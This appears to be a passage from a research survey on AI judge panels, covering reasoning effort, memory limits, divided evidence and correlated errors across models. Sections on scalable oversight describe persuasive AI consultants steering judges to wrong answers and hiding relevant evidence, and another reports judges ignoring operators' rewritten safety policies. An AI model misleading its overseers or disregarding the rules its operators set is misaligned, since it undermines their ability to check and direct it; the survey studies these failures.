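In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared judges that differed only in whether reasoning was on. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to choose the better of two responses on three standard test sets. Reasoning helped most with mathematics and code, where a judge has to check individual steps. It helped little with safety and general knowledge, and sometimes made the verdicts worse. The two modes usually agreed on factual recall and short answers. Zhang and colleagues read examples where reasoning had made the verdict worse, and found that the judge had widened the question and brought in irrelevant considerations.

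They then trained a small program, called a router, to decide from each item's text whether to switch reasoning on. On new items similar to its training data, the router matched and often beat the accuracy of always reasoning, at about half the cost. It could beat constant reasoning only by finding items on which the quick verdict was more likely to be right. Random slips can't be predicted from an item's text, so this is some of the best evidence that switching reasoning off produces crossing errors that are more than noise.

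The benefit of choosing the right mode shrank as the models grew, because the larger judges were already more accurate without reasoning. All three models are small by current standards, so the strongest judges may benefit little.

### Judges at different effort settings

Changing the effort setting of a judge that already reasons usually has a much smaller effect. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested 60 judge designs, combining ten models, three prompts and two effort levels (low and medium). The judges marked 600 answers to very hard exam questions as correct or incorrect.

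Effort affected neither accuracy nor leniency, which the study defines as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. Changing only the effort altered average accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and reversed 2.0% of verdicts. On the 47 most ambiguous items, it reversed 13.5% of verdicts but moved accuracy by only 0.3 points, so about as many reversals corrected an error as introduced one. Changing the model reversed 36.5% of the verdicts on those items.

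However, effort could make little difference here. Every judge received the correct answer along with the one to mark, so the task was mostly to compare the two, and average accuracy was 96.5%. The gold labels also came largely from the judges themselves. If at least 90% of the designs agreed on an item, their majority verdict counted as correct, so a mistake that nearly all the judges made at both effort levels would have counted as a success.

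Grayzel's judges had a task that required more reasoning. They read an olympiad problem, a reference solution and a candidate proof, and decided whether the proof deserved a pass. On 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with human graders 72% of the time at minimal effort and 84% at the highest setting. Agreement of 72% is poor, since a judge that marked every proof as a fail would have agreed with the graders 71.5% of the time on a second sample from the same collection.

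Raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning effort from the default setting to high did not change its agreement with the graders, which was 84.0% on the second sample at both settings. Its reasoning grew from about 2,400 tokens per proof to about 10,400, and the cost of 200 gradings rose from $7.07 to $28.61.

Ten of Gemini's verdicts changed between the two settings. Since the totals were equal, each setting must have been right on five of them. An operator with both verdicts would have had no reason to prefer either judge on those ten proofs, but good reason to send them to a person, because the high-effort judge was wrong on half of them, compared with 27 of the other 190. The disagreement looks informative, but Grayzel ran Gemini only once at each setting, and a second run at the same setting might have picked out the doubtful proofs just as well.

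### The errors that more effort did not fix

Rao and Callison-Burch made that comparison as part of a larger test of whether judges that reason differ from judges that do not. They started with Jev, a "decision model" made by TypeSafe that returns a probability for each permitted answer. Jev writes no text, so it has no visible reasoning budget. They compared it with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 5,003 judgments, each applying one criterion to one piece of work, such as the grammar of a learner's essay or the content of a chemistry answer.

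Jev was compared with three language models on nine sets of items. It was clearly more accurate in four of the 27 comparisons and clearly less accurate in four, with no clear difference in the other 19. The language models cost between 29 and 325 times as much as Jev. Combining the two kinds of judge would have been very attractive if the language models' reasoning had led them to make different mistakes from Jev's.

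Rao and Callison-Burch tested this by taking Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets, 84 in all, and looking up the three language models' verdicts on the same items. Of those 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Some repetition would occur anyway, because judges that are all stricter than the human raters will often give the same low mark. They therefore worked out how often each language model gave that particular wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label, and from this expected 50.3% of the verdicts to repeat Jev's error.

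They repeated the analysis with the language models set to high reasoning effort, and again with a more expensive model from each company: GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In another run, the original judges read all the criteria for a piece of work at once.

| Language-model judges | Verdicts repeating Jev's confident errors | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort, one criterion at a time | 96.0% | 50.3% |
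| Default effort, all criteria at once | 96.8% | 50.7% |
| High effort | 97.2% | 51.2% |
| More expensive models | 94.8% | 52.0% |

At high effort, the median of the three language models' verdicts matched Jev's wrong answer on all 84 items. Using more expensive models is an imperfect test of capacity because two were older than the cheaper models they replaced, and GPT-5.6 Terra wrote less than half as much reasoning as Luna.

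Some of these errors may not be failures of judgment. Seventy-two of the 84 came from sets with several human raters, and the raters disagreed on 62 of those. If the raters followed a convention that the written criterion leaves out, a judge won't find it by reasoning more about the criterion. But the judges also repeated errors on items where the raters were unanimous.

High effort otherwise changed little. It moved each language model's overall accuracy by at most half a percentage point. To find out how many verdicts it changed, Rao and Callison-Burch reran a tenth of the material twice, once at high effort and once with the original settings. Luna returned its original verdict 83.7% of the time at high effort and 83.6% with the original settings, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so 78.9% and 80.4% of the time. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a clear difference, at 94.0% and 97.0%. So for Luna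 and DeepSeek, a high-effort copy would have disagreed with the original about as often as an ordinary second run did.

These results also held for a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, though the overlap was smaller than for Jev. The language models repeated 86.5% of the Decider's confident errors, against an expected 47.9%, and the more expensive ones repeated 79.8%. A judge without visible reasoning can also be the stronger one. On the learner essays, the Decider matched the human label exactly 47.1% of the time, compared with 29.8% for the best language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini was right on only 9.4% of the judgments that the Decider got wrong, so here the dissent of the judge with reasoning carried little information.

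### Escalating from a quick judge to a slow one

A common way to combine a quick judge with a slow one is a cascade. The quick judge handles every item, and the system passes an item to the slow judge only when the quick judge's confidence falls below a threshold. This saves money without losing much accuracy if the quick judge is usually right when it is confident. A cascade is more accurate than the slow judge alone only if the quick judge is right more often than the slow judge would have been on the items that aren't passed on.

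Jev met the first condition on seven of the nine sets of items, where a cascade that started with Jev could match the best language model for less than half its cost. It mostly failed the second. When the threshold was chosen on one half of the items and tested on the other, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 1.5 percentage points, and on six sets the cascade did worse. Even when the threshold was chosen on the test items, which inflates the result, the largest gain was 2.0 points.

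High effort raised that optimistic figure to 2.7 points, partly because the best single judge on that set had become slightly worse. The figure reached 3.7 points when the more expensive models were the slow judges, but only 1.7 when Rao and Callison-Burch compared the cascades with the best judge from either price range. Cascades that started with the Decider gained at most 1.8 points in any condition, largely because the Decider was often already the best single judge.

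Relying on confidence also makes a cascade miss the errors that most need catching, because it never passes on the verdicts where Jev is most confident. The language models repeated Jev's mistakes most often on those same verdicts. Taking the median of several judges' marks did no better, and never clearly beat the most accurate judge in the group.

### Where the budget matters

The table puts the effort experiments on judges side by side.

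| Study | Judge | Settings compared | Change in accuracy | Verdicts that changed | Changed on a plain rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayzel | GPT-OSS-120B | Minimal and highest | +12 points | Not reported | Not reported |
| Grayzel | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Default and high | None | 5% | Not tested |
| Vaugrante and Hagendorff | Ten models | Low and medium | 0.1 points | 2.0% | Not tested |
| *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* | GPT-5.6 Luna | Default and high | Under 0.1 points | 16.3% | 16.4% |
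| *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Default and high | +0.5 points | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Default and high | −0.4 points | 21.1% | 19.6% |

The one large effect comes from a hard task and a very low starting point. Checking a proof takes many steps, and GPT-OSS-120B probably didn't complete them at minimal effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro already wrote 2,400 tokens at its default setting, so it may have done most of the useful checking without the extra budget. The judges in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study were given the answer and made few errors for reasoning to correct. Judges made many errors on the rubric items, but longer reasoning could apparently correct few of them.

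The type of task can also explain why the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, responded so differently in two studies. Hu and Wang's sums need so few tokens that even a low limit is enough, while a proof can use all the tokens allowed. Grayzel also compared more extreme settings.

For a panel, this leaves a fairly narrow range in which varying the budget could help. If the smaller budget is too small for the task, the judge mostly adds mistakes on items that the same judge with a larger budget gets right. If both budgets are ample, the two judges disagree about as often as two runs of either one. The most promising option is to pair a judge with reasoning off and one with reasoning on, because Zhang and colleagues' router shows that the verdict without reasoning is sometimes predictably better. Kohli's finding that errors became more alike when all nine judges reasoned is another reason to try this.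 However, none of these studies compares how often the judge without reasoning corrects the one with reasoning to how often a second run with reasoning would.

Running the judge again at the same budget is a strong alternative to varying the budget. Grayzel ran GPT-OSS-120B three times at its highest reasoning setting and passed a proof only if all three runs passed it. Agreement with the human graders rose from an average of 85.1% for single runs to 88.8%.

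## Varying memory and access to evidence

An operator can also limit the material available to a judge when it reaches its verdict. Under a *memory limit*, every judge reads everything but keeps a small part and answers from that part alone. With *divided evidence*, each judge reads a different part of the material and can consult it while answering. In the kettle case, one judge might have the page on sale goods and another the page on faulty goods.

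A judge with a memory limit should mostly make nested errors, although two such judges could correct each other if they kept different notes. Judges who each see a different part of the evidence are more likely to make crossing errors.

### A memory with four slots

A language model can look back at any word of a text that fits into its input, but people can't do this once a page is gone. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, measured this difference on ten tasks and then built an agent with an artificial memory limit.

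In two of the tasks, people recall a list of digits, forwards or backwards. In three more, they keep track of a changing sequence to say whether a letter matches an earlier one, whether a word has appeared before, or which city each of several people now lives in. In the other five, they study a factual passage, one of two kinds of story, a map or a set of crafting recipes, then answer questions or retell the story without looking back at the material. Fifty people took part, and 40 finished all ten tasks. Nine models did the same tasks.

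Wang and colleagues compared the spread of people's scores with the spread of each model's scores. They first scaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, and then calculated

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \int |F_{\text{people}}(t) - F_{\text{model}}(t)|\,dt,$$

where $F(t)$ is the share of scores at or below $t$. With equal numbers of scores, the integral is the average gap after sorting both sets from lowest to highest. Suppose five people recall 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 digits out of a possible 20, and a model recalls all 20 in each of five runs. The gaps average 13 digits, or 0.65 of the range, so the similarity is 0.35.

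With ordinary instructions, every model recalled 20 digits, while people averaged 6.88. Telling the models to simulate a person in a psychology experiment made almost no difference. Adding a reminder that human memory is limited lowered the digit span of only four of the nine models, and one of those fell below the human average, to 4.34 digits. Prompts worked better for retelling a story, perhaps because a model can easily write a vaguer version of a text that is still in its context.

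The agent, called COMPACTOR, takes the text away. It works in four steps:

1. The model reads what a participant would see. It has one tool for writing a note under a short label and another for deleting a note.
2. The store holds four notes. If it is full, it rejects any note with a new label until the model deletes an old one.
3. When the model has finished its notes, the program removes the original text.
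4. The program calls the model again with only the notes and the question.

The number four comes from a common estimate of how many chunks of information people can hold in working memory. The instructions also tell the model to behave like a person, to put only one to three items of an exact sequence into each note, and to accept that it will lose the rest.

The table gives average scores for people, for GPT-5.4 under three conditions, and for Qwen3-8B (without reasoning) with four slots.

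| Task (highest score) | People | GPT-5.4, ordinary prompt | GPT-5.4, reminded of human limits | GPT-5.4, four slots | Qwen3-8B, four slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits recalled (20) | 6.9 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 8 |
| Words recognised before the third error (100) | 34.5 | 100 | 100 | 19.2 | 44.8 |
| Questions on a factual passage (10) | 7.1 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| Questions on the order of events in a story (10) | 8.0 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.6 | 7.4 |
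| Questions on a map (15) | 11.0 | 15 | 15 | 14.9 | 13.8 |

The four-slot limit brought most scores closer to people's. Averaged over the ten tasks, the similarity for Qwen3-8B with reasoning rose from 0.60 to 0.87 with the limit, while it was 0.68 with the reminder. For Claude Opus 4.6, the limit raised it only from 0.60 to 0.67. For the two models on which Wang and colleagues tried both, a plain summary of the text worked less well than the four labelled notes.

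The same limit affects models very differently. Four notes of three digits should hold only 12 digits, but Claude Opus 4.6 recalled all 20, GPT-5.4 recalled 19, and Llama 3 8B recalled none. The program limits the number of notes but not their length, so the first two models must have put more in each note than the instructions allowed. Someone who wants judges with comparable memories would do better to cap the length of the notes and check what each judge kept.

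A high similarity also doesn't mean that the simulated participants differ from each other as people do. In the example above, a model that recalled exactly seven digits every time would score 0.94. Something like this seems to have happened in the experiment. With four slots, every model's average digit span was a whole number, which would be very unlikely if its span had varied between runs as people's spans do. Llama 3.3 70B averaged exactly 7 and scored 0.93. Wang and colleagues say they did not design the method to capture differences between people. A panel of judges limited in this way would be more like copies of one forgetful judge than a group of different judges.

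### Forgetting different things

A judge's score also doesn't show which facts the judge has lost. In the digit task, Wang and colleagues found that people and models made different kinds of mistakes. Only 55% of people's wrong answers had the right number of digits, compared with 87% for models that had only the reminder. Those models typically reproduced the whole list with one or two digits changed in the middle. The four-slot agent usually gave the beginning of the list and left out the end.

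The difference shows in how often one error follows another. After a wrong digit, people got the next digit wrong 71.2% of the time, compared with 56.1% for models with the reminder and 94.1% for the four-slot agent. People who lose their place often find it again, but the four-slot agent can't recall the last digits because it never stored them.

The agent's instructions partly explain this, because they describe people as forming chunks "starting from the beginning" when they have to repeat a sequence exactly. A judge's notes on a document don't have to follow that order. But if several judges did fill their slots from the top of the returns policy, the memory limit would cause all of them to lose the exception for faulty goods further down.

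A judge also chooses what to keep based on what it expects to need. COMPACTOR takes its notes before it sees the question. A judge that read the policy before it knew about the kettle would have to guess which rules would matter, while one that read the customer's message first could look for rules on faults. Changing judges' reading order might therefore vary their errors more usefully than changing their number of slots. If a judge with six slots keeps the same four items as a judge with four slots, plus two more, their errors are nested again.

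Wang and colleagues also tried to teach GPT-5.4 to imitate human memory by showing it examples. When they showed it five people's complete answers on a task, its scores on that task became more human-like. Showing it five people's answers on a different memory task hardly helped, so the model had apparently learned how people perform on one task rather than how human memory works in general.

A last experiment tested whether texts that are hard for people to remember are also hard for a model with limited memory. It used ten fictional biographies, each written in four versions with easy wording, harder wording, repeated key facts, or added irrelevant details. A hundred people each read one version and answered questions after it disappeared. Llama 3 8B with four memory slots predicted which of two texts people would remember better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It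 was the best model, but its ranking of the four versions still differed from people's.

### Making models read more like people

Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, began limiting models' memories because they wanted to predict how long people look at each word. The usual predictor is a word's *surprisal*, $-\log p(\text{word} \mid \text{context})$, which is large when the model gives the word a low probability. Readers tend to slow down at such words.

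Early results suggested that a shorter memory made language models more human-like. In *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2022) varied how much of the sentence so far a model could see, from all the preceding words to only one. Surprisal from the largest GPT-2 model improved predictions of English gaze times by about a third more with one preceding word than with the full sentence so far. For the smallest GPT-2, the gain was only about a tenth. Results in Japanese were in the same direction.

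But Kuribayashi and colleagues never gave the models more than one sentence of context. In *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference*, Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues (2026) extended the range to 1,023 tokens. They again found a small peak at about two to four tokens in most of their data, but the best predictions came with 500 to 1,000. Long contexts help partly because readers remember who and what a text is about. When Kajikawa and colleagues replaced repeated names and nouns with pronouns in the text the models saw, the advantage of a long context shrank by 20% to 40%.

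Two other recent studies also found no clear benefit from limiting a model's memory when predicting reading times. Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static and Linear*, trained small models with several kinds of built-in memory limit and tested them on six reading-time datasets. None predicted reading times significantly better than an ordinary model, and those that could attend only to the last few tokens at each layer were significantly worse. Limits that depended on the intervening words did slightly better than limits based on distance alone. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, found that models trained with a fading memory learned language better but predicted reading times worse. Cutting a judge's context to a short window is therefore a doubtful way to make it read like a person.

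One older study is closer to what AI judges do because it concerns judgments. People often accept a sentence that makes no sense if a nearby word fits. They rate "the drawer with the knife cuts" as more plausible than "the drawer with the handle cuts", although the subject of both is the drawer, which can't cut. A common explanation is that readers search memory for the subject and sometimes retrieve the wrong noun. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (Timkey and Linzen, 2023) describes a model with only one attention head, the component that looks up earlier words. The smallest GPT-2 has 144. The wrong noun interfered with the model's retrieval in the same conditions as it does for people. But GPT-2's surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each word is to the model, showed the same pattern, so the effect does not require such a small memory. The main benefit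 of using a single head is that it is easier to see which word the model retrieved.

### Adding a second task

A researcher can also give a model a second task instead of removing text. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026) mixed sums into sentences, as in "The 2 cocktail + blended 3 =". The model had to solve the sums and then answer a question about the sentence. Some sentences were plausible ("The bartender blended the cocktail") and others reversed the roles ("The cocktail blended the bartender"). When people have a second task to do, they tend to understand the reversed sentences as the plausible events they resemble.

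In one comparison condition, the sentence contained no sums. In the other, it contained sums that the model could ignore, which separates the effect of doing arithmetic from that of reading a garbled sentence.

For four of the six sentence types, GPT-4o made more errors on implausible sentences when it had to do the sums than in either comparison condition. The accuracy of the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini also fell, but stayed close to 100%. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 made about as many errors when ignoring the sums as when solving them, so distraction from the added text and a memory limit explain their errors equally well.

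In a human comparison, the gap in accuracy between plausible and implausible sentences was 2.5 percentage points without sums, 3.5 with sums to ignore and 6.4 with sums to solve. Only 14 people remained after exclusions, too few for Emura and Sugawara to run statistical tests.

For a panel, the direction of these errors matters more than their number. A judge that cannot fully process a text relies on what such texts usually mean, and judges with similar training will have similar expectations. This might help in the kettle case, because shops usually take back faulty goods. But if the policy contained an unusual rule, every overloaded judge would be likely to miss it in the same way. This resembles the shared bias that Crawford and colleagues found in people with imprecise memories.

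### Which readers models resemble

Before testing whether limits can make one model resemble several kinds of reader, we would need to know which kind it resembles without them. In *Language models emulate certain cognitive profiles*, Haller, Bolliger and Jaeger (2024) used reading times from 61 German speakers who had also taken 13 tests of memory, attention, intelligence and reading fluency. For each test, they split the readers at the median score and compared how well five language models predicted the reading times of each half.

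Surprisal from all five models was a better fit for readers with smaller vocabularies. Haller and colleagues conclude that the models behave like readers with low verbal intelligence. Although the models were trained on billions of words, they still give a rare word a lower probability than a common one, while a well-read person may read the rare word without difficulty.

The results for working memory are contradictory. Surprisal fitted readers better if they scored low on operation span, a test of remembering items while doing sums. A related measure, the model's uncertainty before each word appears, fitted high scorers better. The same model can therefore resemble a reader with weak or strong working memory, depending on the measure. Haller and colleagues also warn that a person's sensitivity to surprisal varies from day to day, which makes it an unreliable basis for a profile. More suitable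 data are becoming available. *STRUCTURALCOST* (2026) combines word-by-word reading times with a similar memory test, and is intended to help make language models process language more like people.

None of these experiments on reading and load shows that a memory limit makes a judge right when it would be wrong with full access. Dividing the evidence gives the best reason to expect such cases.

### Why different evidence can produce crossing errors

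Machine learning researchers have divided evidence among models since the 1990s. In the random subspace method, which Tin Kam Ho described in 1998, many decision trees learn from the same examples, but each tree uses only a random selection of their features. Suppose the trees predict who will repay a loan, and postcode is a misleading clue. Trees without the postcode can't be misled by it, so they may outvote the ones that have it. Each tree is usually a little less accurate than one with all the features, but the vote can be more accurate because the trees make mistakes about different people.

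Co-training, which Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell introduced in the same year, uses two separate *views* of each item. To classify a web page, for example, one program reads the words on the page and another reads the words in links that point to it. Each program labels new pages on which it is confident, and the other learns from those labels. This works well under two conditions. Each view must be enough to determine the right label, and the views must be independent once the label is fixed:

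$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid y) = P(x_1 \mid y)\,P(x_2 \mid y).$$

The first condition gives each program a good chance of being right. The second prevents one program's mistakes from lining up with the other's.

The same two conditions determine whether a panel of judges has useful disagreements, even though the panel doesn't learn from its own votes. If the second condition fails, the judges tend to make the same mistakes, and resolving their disagreements doesn't correct those mistakes.

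Dividing the evidence is an attempt to make different items hard for different judges, in terms of Littlewood and Miller's model of software written by different methods. For the kettle, one judge could read the returns policy and another could read the shop's past decisions about faulty sale goods. Either source would be enough to reach the right verdict, and if the first judge overlooked the exception in the policy, that wouldn't make the second misread the past decisions. But if staff had overlooked the same exception for years, the past decisions would repeat the error, and the second source would only appear independent.

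### When only one judge sees the decisive passage

Cutting a document into pieces usually breaks the first condition. Suppose a shop splits its returns policy between three judges, who must decide whether a customer can return a faulty sale item. The first judge reads that customers cannot return sale goods, and the second reads the section on refunds, which repeats that sale purchases are final. Both vote to refuse the return. The third reads that the exclusion does not cover faults and votes to accept the return. Each judge has read its own page correctly, but the panel refuses the return because the two judges in the majority did not see the exception for faults.

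The numbers are discouraging if this happens often. Suppose that on such items the judge with the decisive passage is right 90% of the time. The other two know only the general rule, which points the wrong way, and are right 10% of the time. If their errors are otherwise independent, the majority is right with probability

$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.9^2) + 0.1 \times 0.1^2 = 0.172.$$

The panel's majority vote is right on 17% of items, even though one member is right on 90%. Adding two more judges without the passage lowers the panel's accuracy to about 5%. The disagreement is very informative because the lone dissenter is usually right, but a majority vote overrules that judge.

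Allowing judges to answer "cannot tell" would solve the problem only if they could recognize that they were missing evidence. The judge with the page on sale goods has no reason to suspect that anything is missing, because the page states a complete rule. Giving every judge the headings of the whole policy might help, since a judge that saw "Faulty goods" in the list could tell that it lacked a relevant page. Otherwise, the operator would have to check the passage each vote was based on as well as the vote count.

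Discussion does not reliably bring out the decisive evidence either. Social psychologists study this with *hidden profiles*, tasks in which the facts everyone has favour a wrong option, but the facts known to only one member each together support the right one. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) adapts such tasks for groups of AI agents. A single agent with all the facts can solve each task, but no agent can solve it from its own share. According to *Consilience* (2026), in tests of 15 models on 65 such tasks, groups often settled on a wrong answer even though they had enough information between them, and larger or better-reasoning models were not reliably better at pooling it.

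Social pressure may be part of the problem. In the debate experiments by Carro and colleagues, AI judges sometimes discussed a case before deciding. When the panel consisted of copies of one model, minority judges who were right gave up their answer more often than minority judges who were wrong corrected theirs, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. In panels of different models, the pattern was reversed. These judges differed in their initial beliefs but had all read the same debate, so the result may not hold when judges see different evidence. Still, it suggests that letting three copies of one model discuss a case could lead the one with the faulty-goods page to give up its answer.

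A single judge with the whole file avoids all of these problems. Dividing the evidence among judges is worth considering mainly when the file is too long for one judge to use well, or when it contains separate sources that can each settle the case.

### Judges who never see the source

Oversight researchers have studied the extreme case, in which the judge sees none of the source text. In a typical debate experiment, the debaters have read a long story, but the judge sees only their arguments about it. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI system argues for a single answer and the judge can question it.

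*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Optimising for persuasion helped consultants more when they were defending a wrong answer, and consultants had no opponent to point out the error. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) extended the comparison to more kinds of task and found debate better than consultancy on all of them. When the judge could not see the article being asked about, debate led to better answers than no help, but it did no better than giving the judge the article.

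The debate restores some of what the judge loses without the article, but there is no sign that not having read it helps. If these results carry over to a panel, a judge without the source will usually be wrong when it disagrees with a judge that has it, so its dissent will seldom expose the better-informed judge's mistakes.

Such a judge also depends on whoever chooses the quotations. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments with human judges, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A panel runs the same risk if one AI system chooses the quotations for all its judges. If the system leaves out the clause on faulty goods, no judge can find it, however the operator distributes the other quotations.

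Later experiments have mostly removed this handicap and used a weaker model as the judge instead, with less consistent results. Carro and colleagues hid no text from their judges. When the debaters were based on Claude Opus 4.5, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the drop was not quite statistically significant.

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such differences, based on code and logic tasks whose answers a program can check. A critic's arguments helped the judge when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. In two pairings of models that did not benefit, the judge checked far less once it had the critic's comments, and treated them as testimony. Extra rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference,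 so most of the benefit came from one independent critique.

This suggests that judges with different evidence would do better to share it than to vote. The judge with the faulty-goods page could pass the page to the others along with its finding, and they could check whether the page supports the finding. They would no longer be independent of the first judge, but they could correct its finding if it had misread the exception.

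### Judges that disregard what they read

All of these schemes assume that a judge acts on the material it receives. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 13 models that labelled users' requests as safe or unsafe.

They first added explanations of unfamiliar terms. One set contained 194 English requests that mentioned slang or events from after July 2024, which the models were unlikely to know. Explanations raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. F1 combines the share of unsafe requests a judge flags with the share of its flags that are correct. GPT-OSS gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse with them. Explanations of regional terms in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese requests did not consistently help, and the judges kept the same verdict on more than 70% of those requests whether the added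 text was relevant or not.

An unchanged verdict is not necessarily a fault in this experiment, because the explanations never changed the right answer and the judges probably knew most of the regional terms already. The judges changed their verdicts more often on requests with rare words, as one would hope.

The second experiment is more worrying because the right answer did change. Alloula and colleagues rewrote the safety policy. One version called any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe, and another called any mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, even in a neutral question. On the multilingual requests, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the new policies, but they changed about 5%. Even if all of those changes were correct, the judges missed about two-thirds of the changes they should have made. Removing the original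 policy hardly affected accuracy, which suggests that the judges had already been applying standards from their training.

The judges did not simply fail to understand the new policies. When Alloula and colleagues kept the definitions but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. Most could also follow an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. But the Claude models and the small model Tiny Aya misjudged between 15% and 45% of the texts that were harmful by ordinary standards but allowed by the sports policy.

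Rigid judges would undermine divided evidence. Two judges with different documents may agree because both ignore the documents and rely on similar training, but to the operator their agreement looks like confirmation from two separate sources. In the worked example, if the judge with the decisive passage acts on it only a third of the time, the panel's accuracy on those items drops from 17% to 7%, and following that judge alone is no longer a good alternative.

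Safety may be an unusually hard case, because developers train models extensively on what counts as harmful. Training probably has less effect on a model's verdict about whether a shop should take back a kettle, and the result for ball sports suggests that the model would follow the shop's rules more readily. Neutral verdict labels may also help. An operator can test whether an extract influences the verdicts by running the judge again without it. If the verdicts stay the same, the judge's agreement with another judge that read a different document does not confirm anything in either document.

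## Varying model size and origin

Changing a judge's model affects the judge more than changing its reasoning budget or shortening the extract it reads. The change may move the judge's errors to different items, or it may only add to the errors the judge already shares with the best judge.

### Which models give the same wrong answers

The largest survey is by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On HELM, where every question has three wrong options, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if wrong answers were picked at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of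 which have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13%.

Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes two models more alike in their mistakes. On HELM, models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often, while models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 points more often. Two accurate models from different companies were therefore more alike than two average models from the same company. Origin mattered more on Hugging Face, where a shared company added 7 points and a shared base architecture 8, while the same increase in accuracy added 5. Models that differed more in size agreed slightly less, by about 2 points per standard deviation of size difference, even when accuracy was held constant.

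A company's name doesn't reliably indicate a model's origin. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, though Kim and colleagues know of no published link between the two models.

These figures show which wrong answer models choose, not how often they fail on the same question. A judge that can only pass or fail a reply has one way to be wrong, so two such judges always agree when both are wrong, and what matters is how often both are wrong. Some of the rise with accuracy may also be an artefact of wrong gold labels. Mislabelled questions make up a larger share of a very accurate model's few "errors", and two models that both give the true answer to such a question will appear to share a mistake.

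Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions, which is closer to what a judge does. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the differences between each model's ratings and a human's correlated at about 0.65. Here too, if the human ratings followed a convention that all the models missed, that would count as a shared error.

### A similarity measure that allows for accuracy

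Two models that are each right 95% of the time will agree on most questions even if they have nothing else in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that removes this effect, called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA):

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

The observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to its own stated probabilities. For one question, that is the sum of $p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$ over the options $o$, and $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the average over all questions. The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is what two independent models would reach. If they put average probabilities $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ on the right option, and every question has $m$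 options, then

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}.$$

CAPA is 0 for models that agree only as often as independent ones would, and it cannot exceed 1.

Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, and state no probabilities. One is right on 80 and the other on 70. Both are right on 62 and both are wrong on 12, and on nine of those 12 they choose the same wrong option. Observed agreement is 0.62 + 0.09 = 0.71, and expected agreement is 0.56 + 0.06/3 = 0.58. CAPA is therefore 0.13/0.42, or 0.31. If the two had always chosen different wrong options, CAPA would be 0.10. If there were only two possible verdicts, all 12 shared errors would count as agreement and CAPA would be 0.32, close to the phi coefficient of 0.33.

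Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. On both question sets, more accurate models made more similar errors. Errors were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and using a different architecture did not seem to prevent it. These results cover only multiple-choice questions and models available by early 2025, but Li and colleagues' finding that 32 newer judges were worth about two independent votes suggests that the problem persists.

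### Less correlation without fewer shared errors

Even with a less correlated judge, a panel may still share about as many errors as before. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters assess the same true and false claims. They read most of the verdicts with two types of linear probe, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity.

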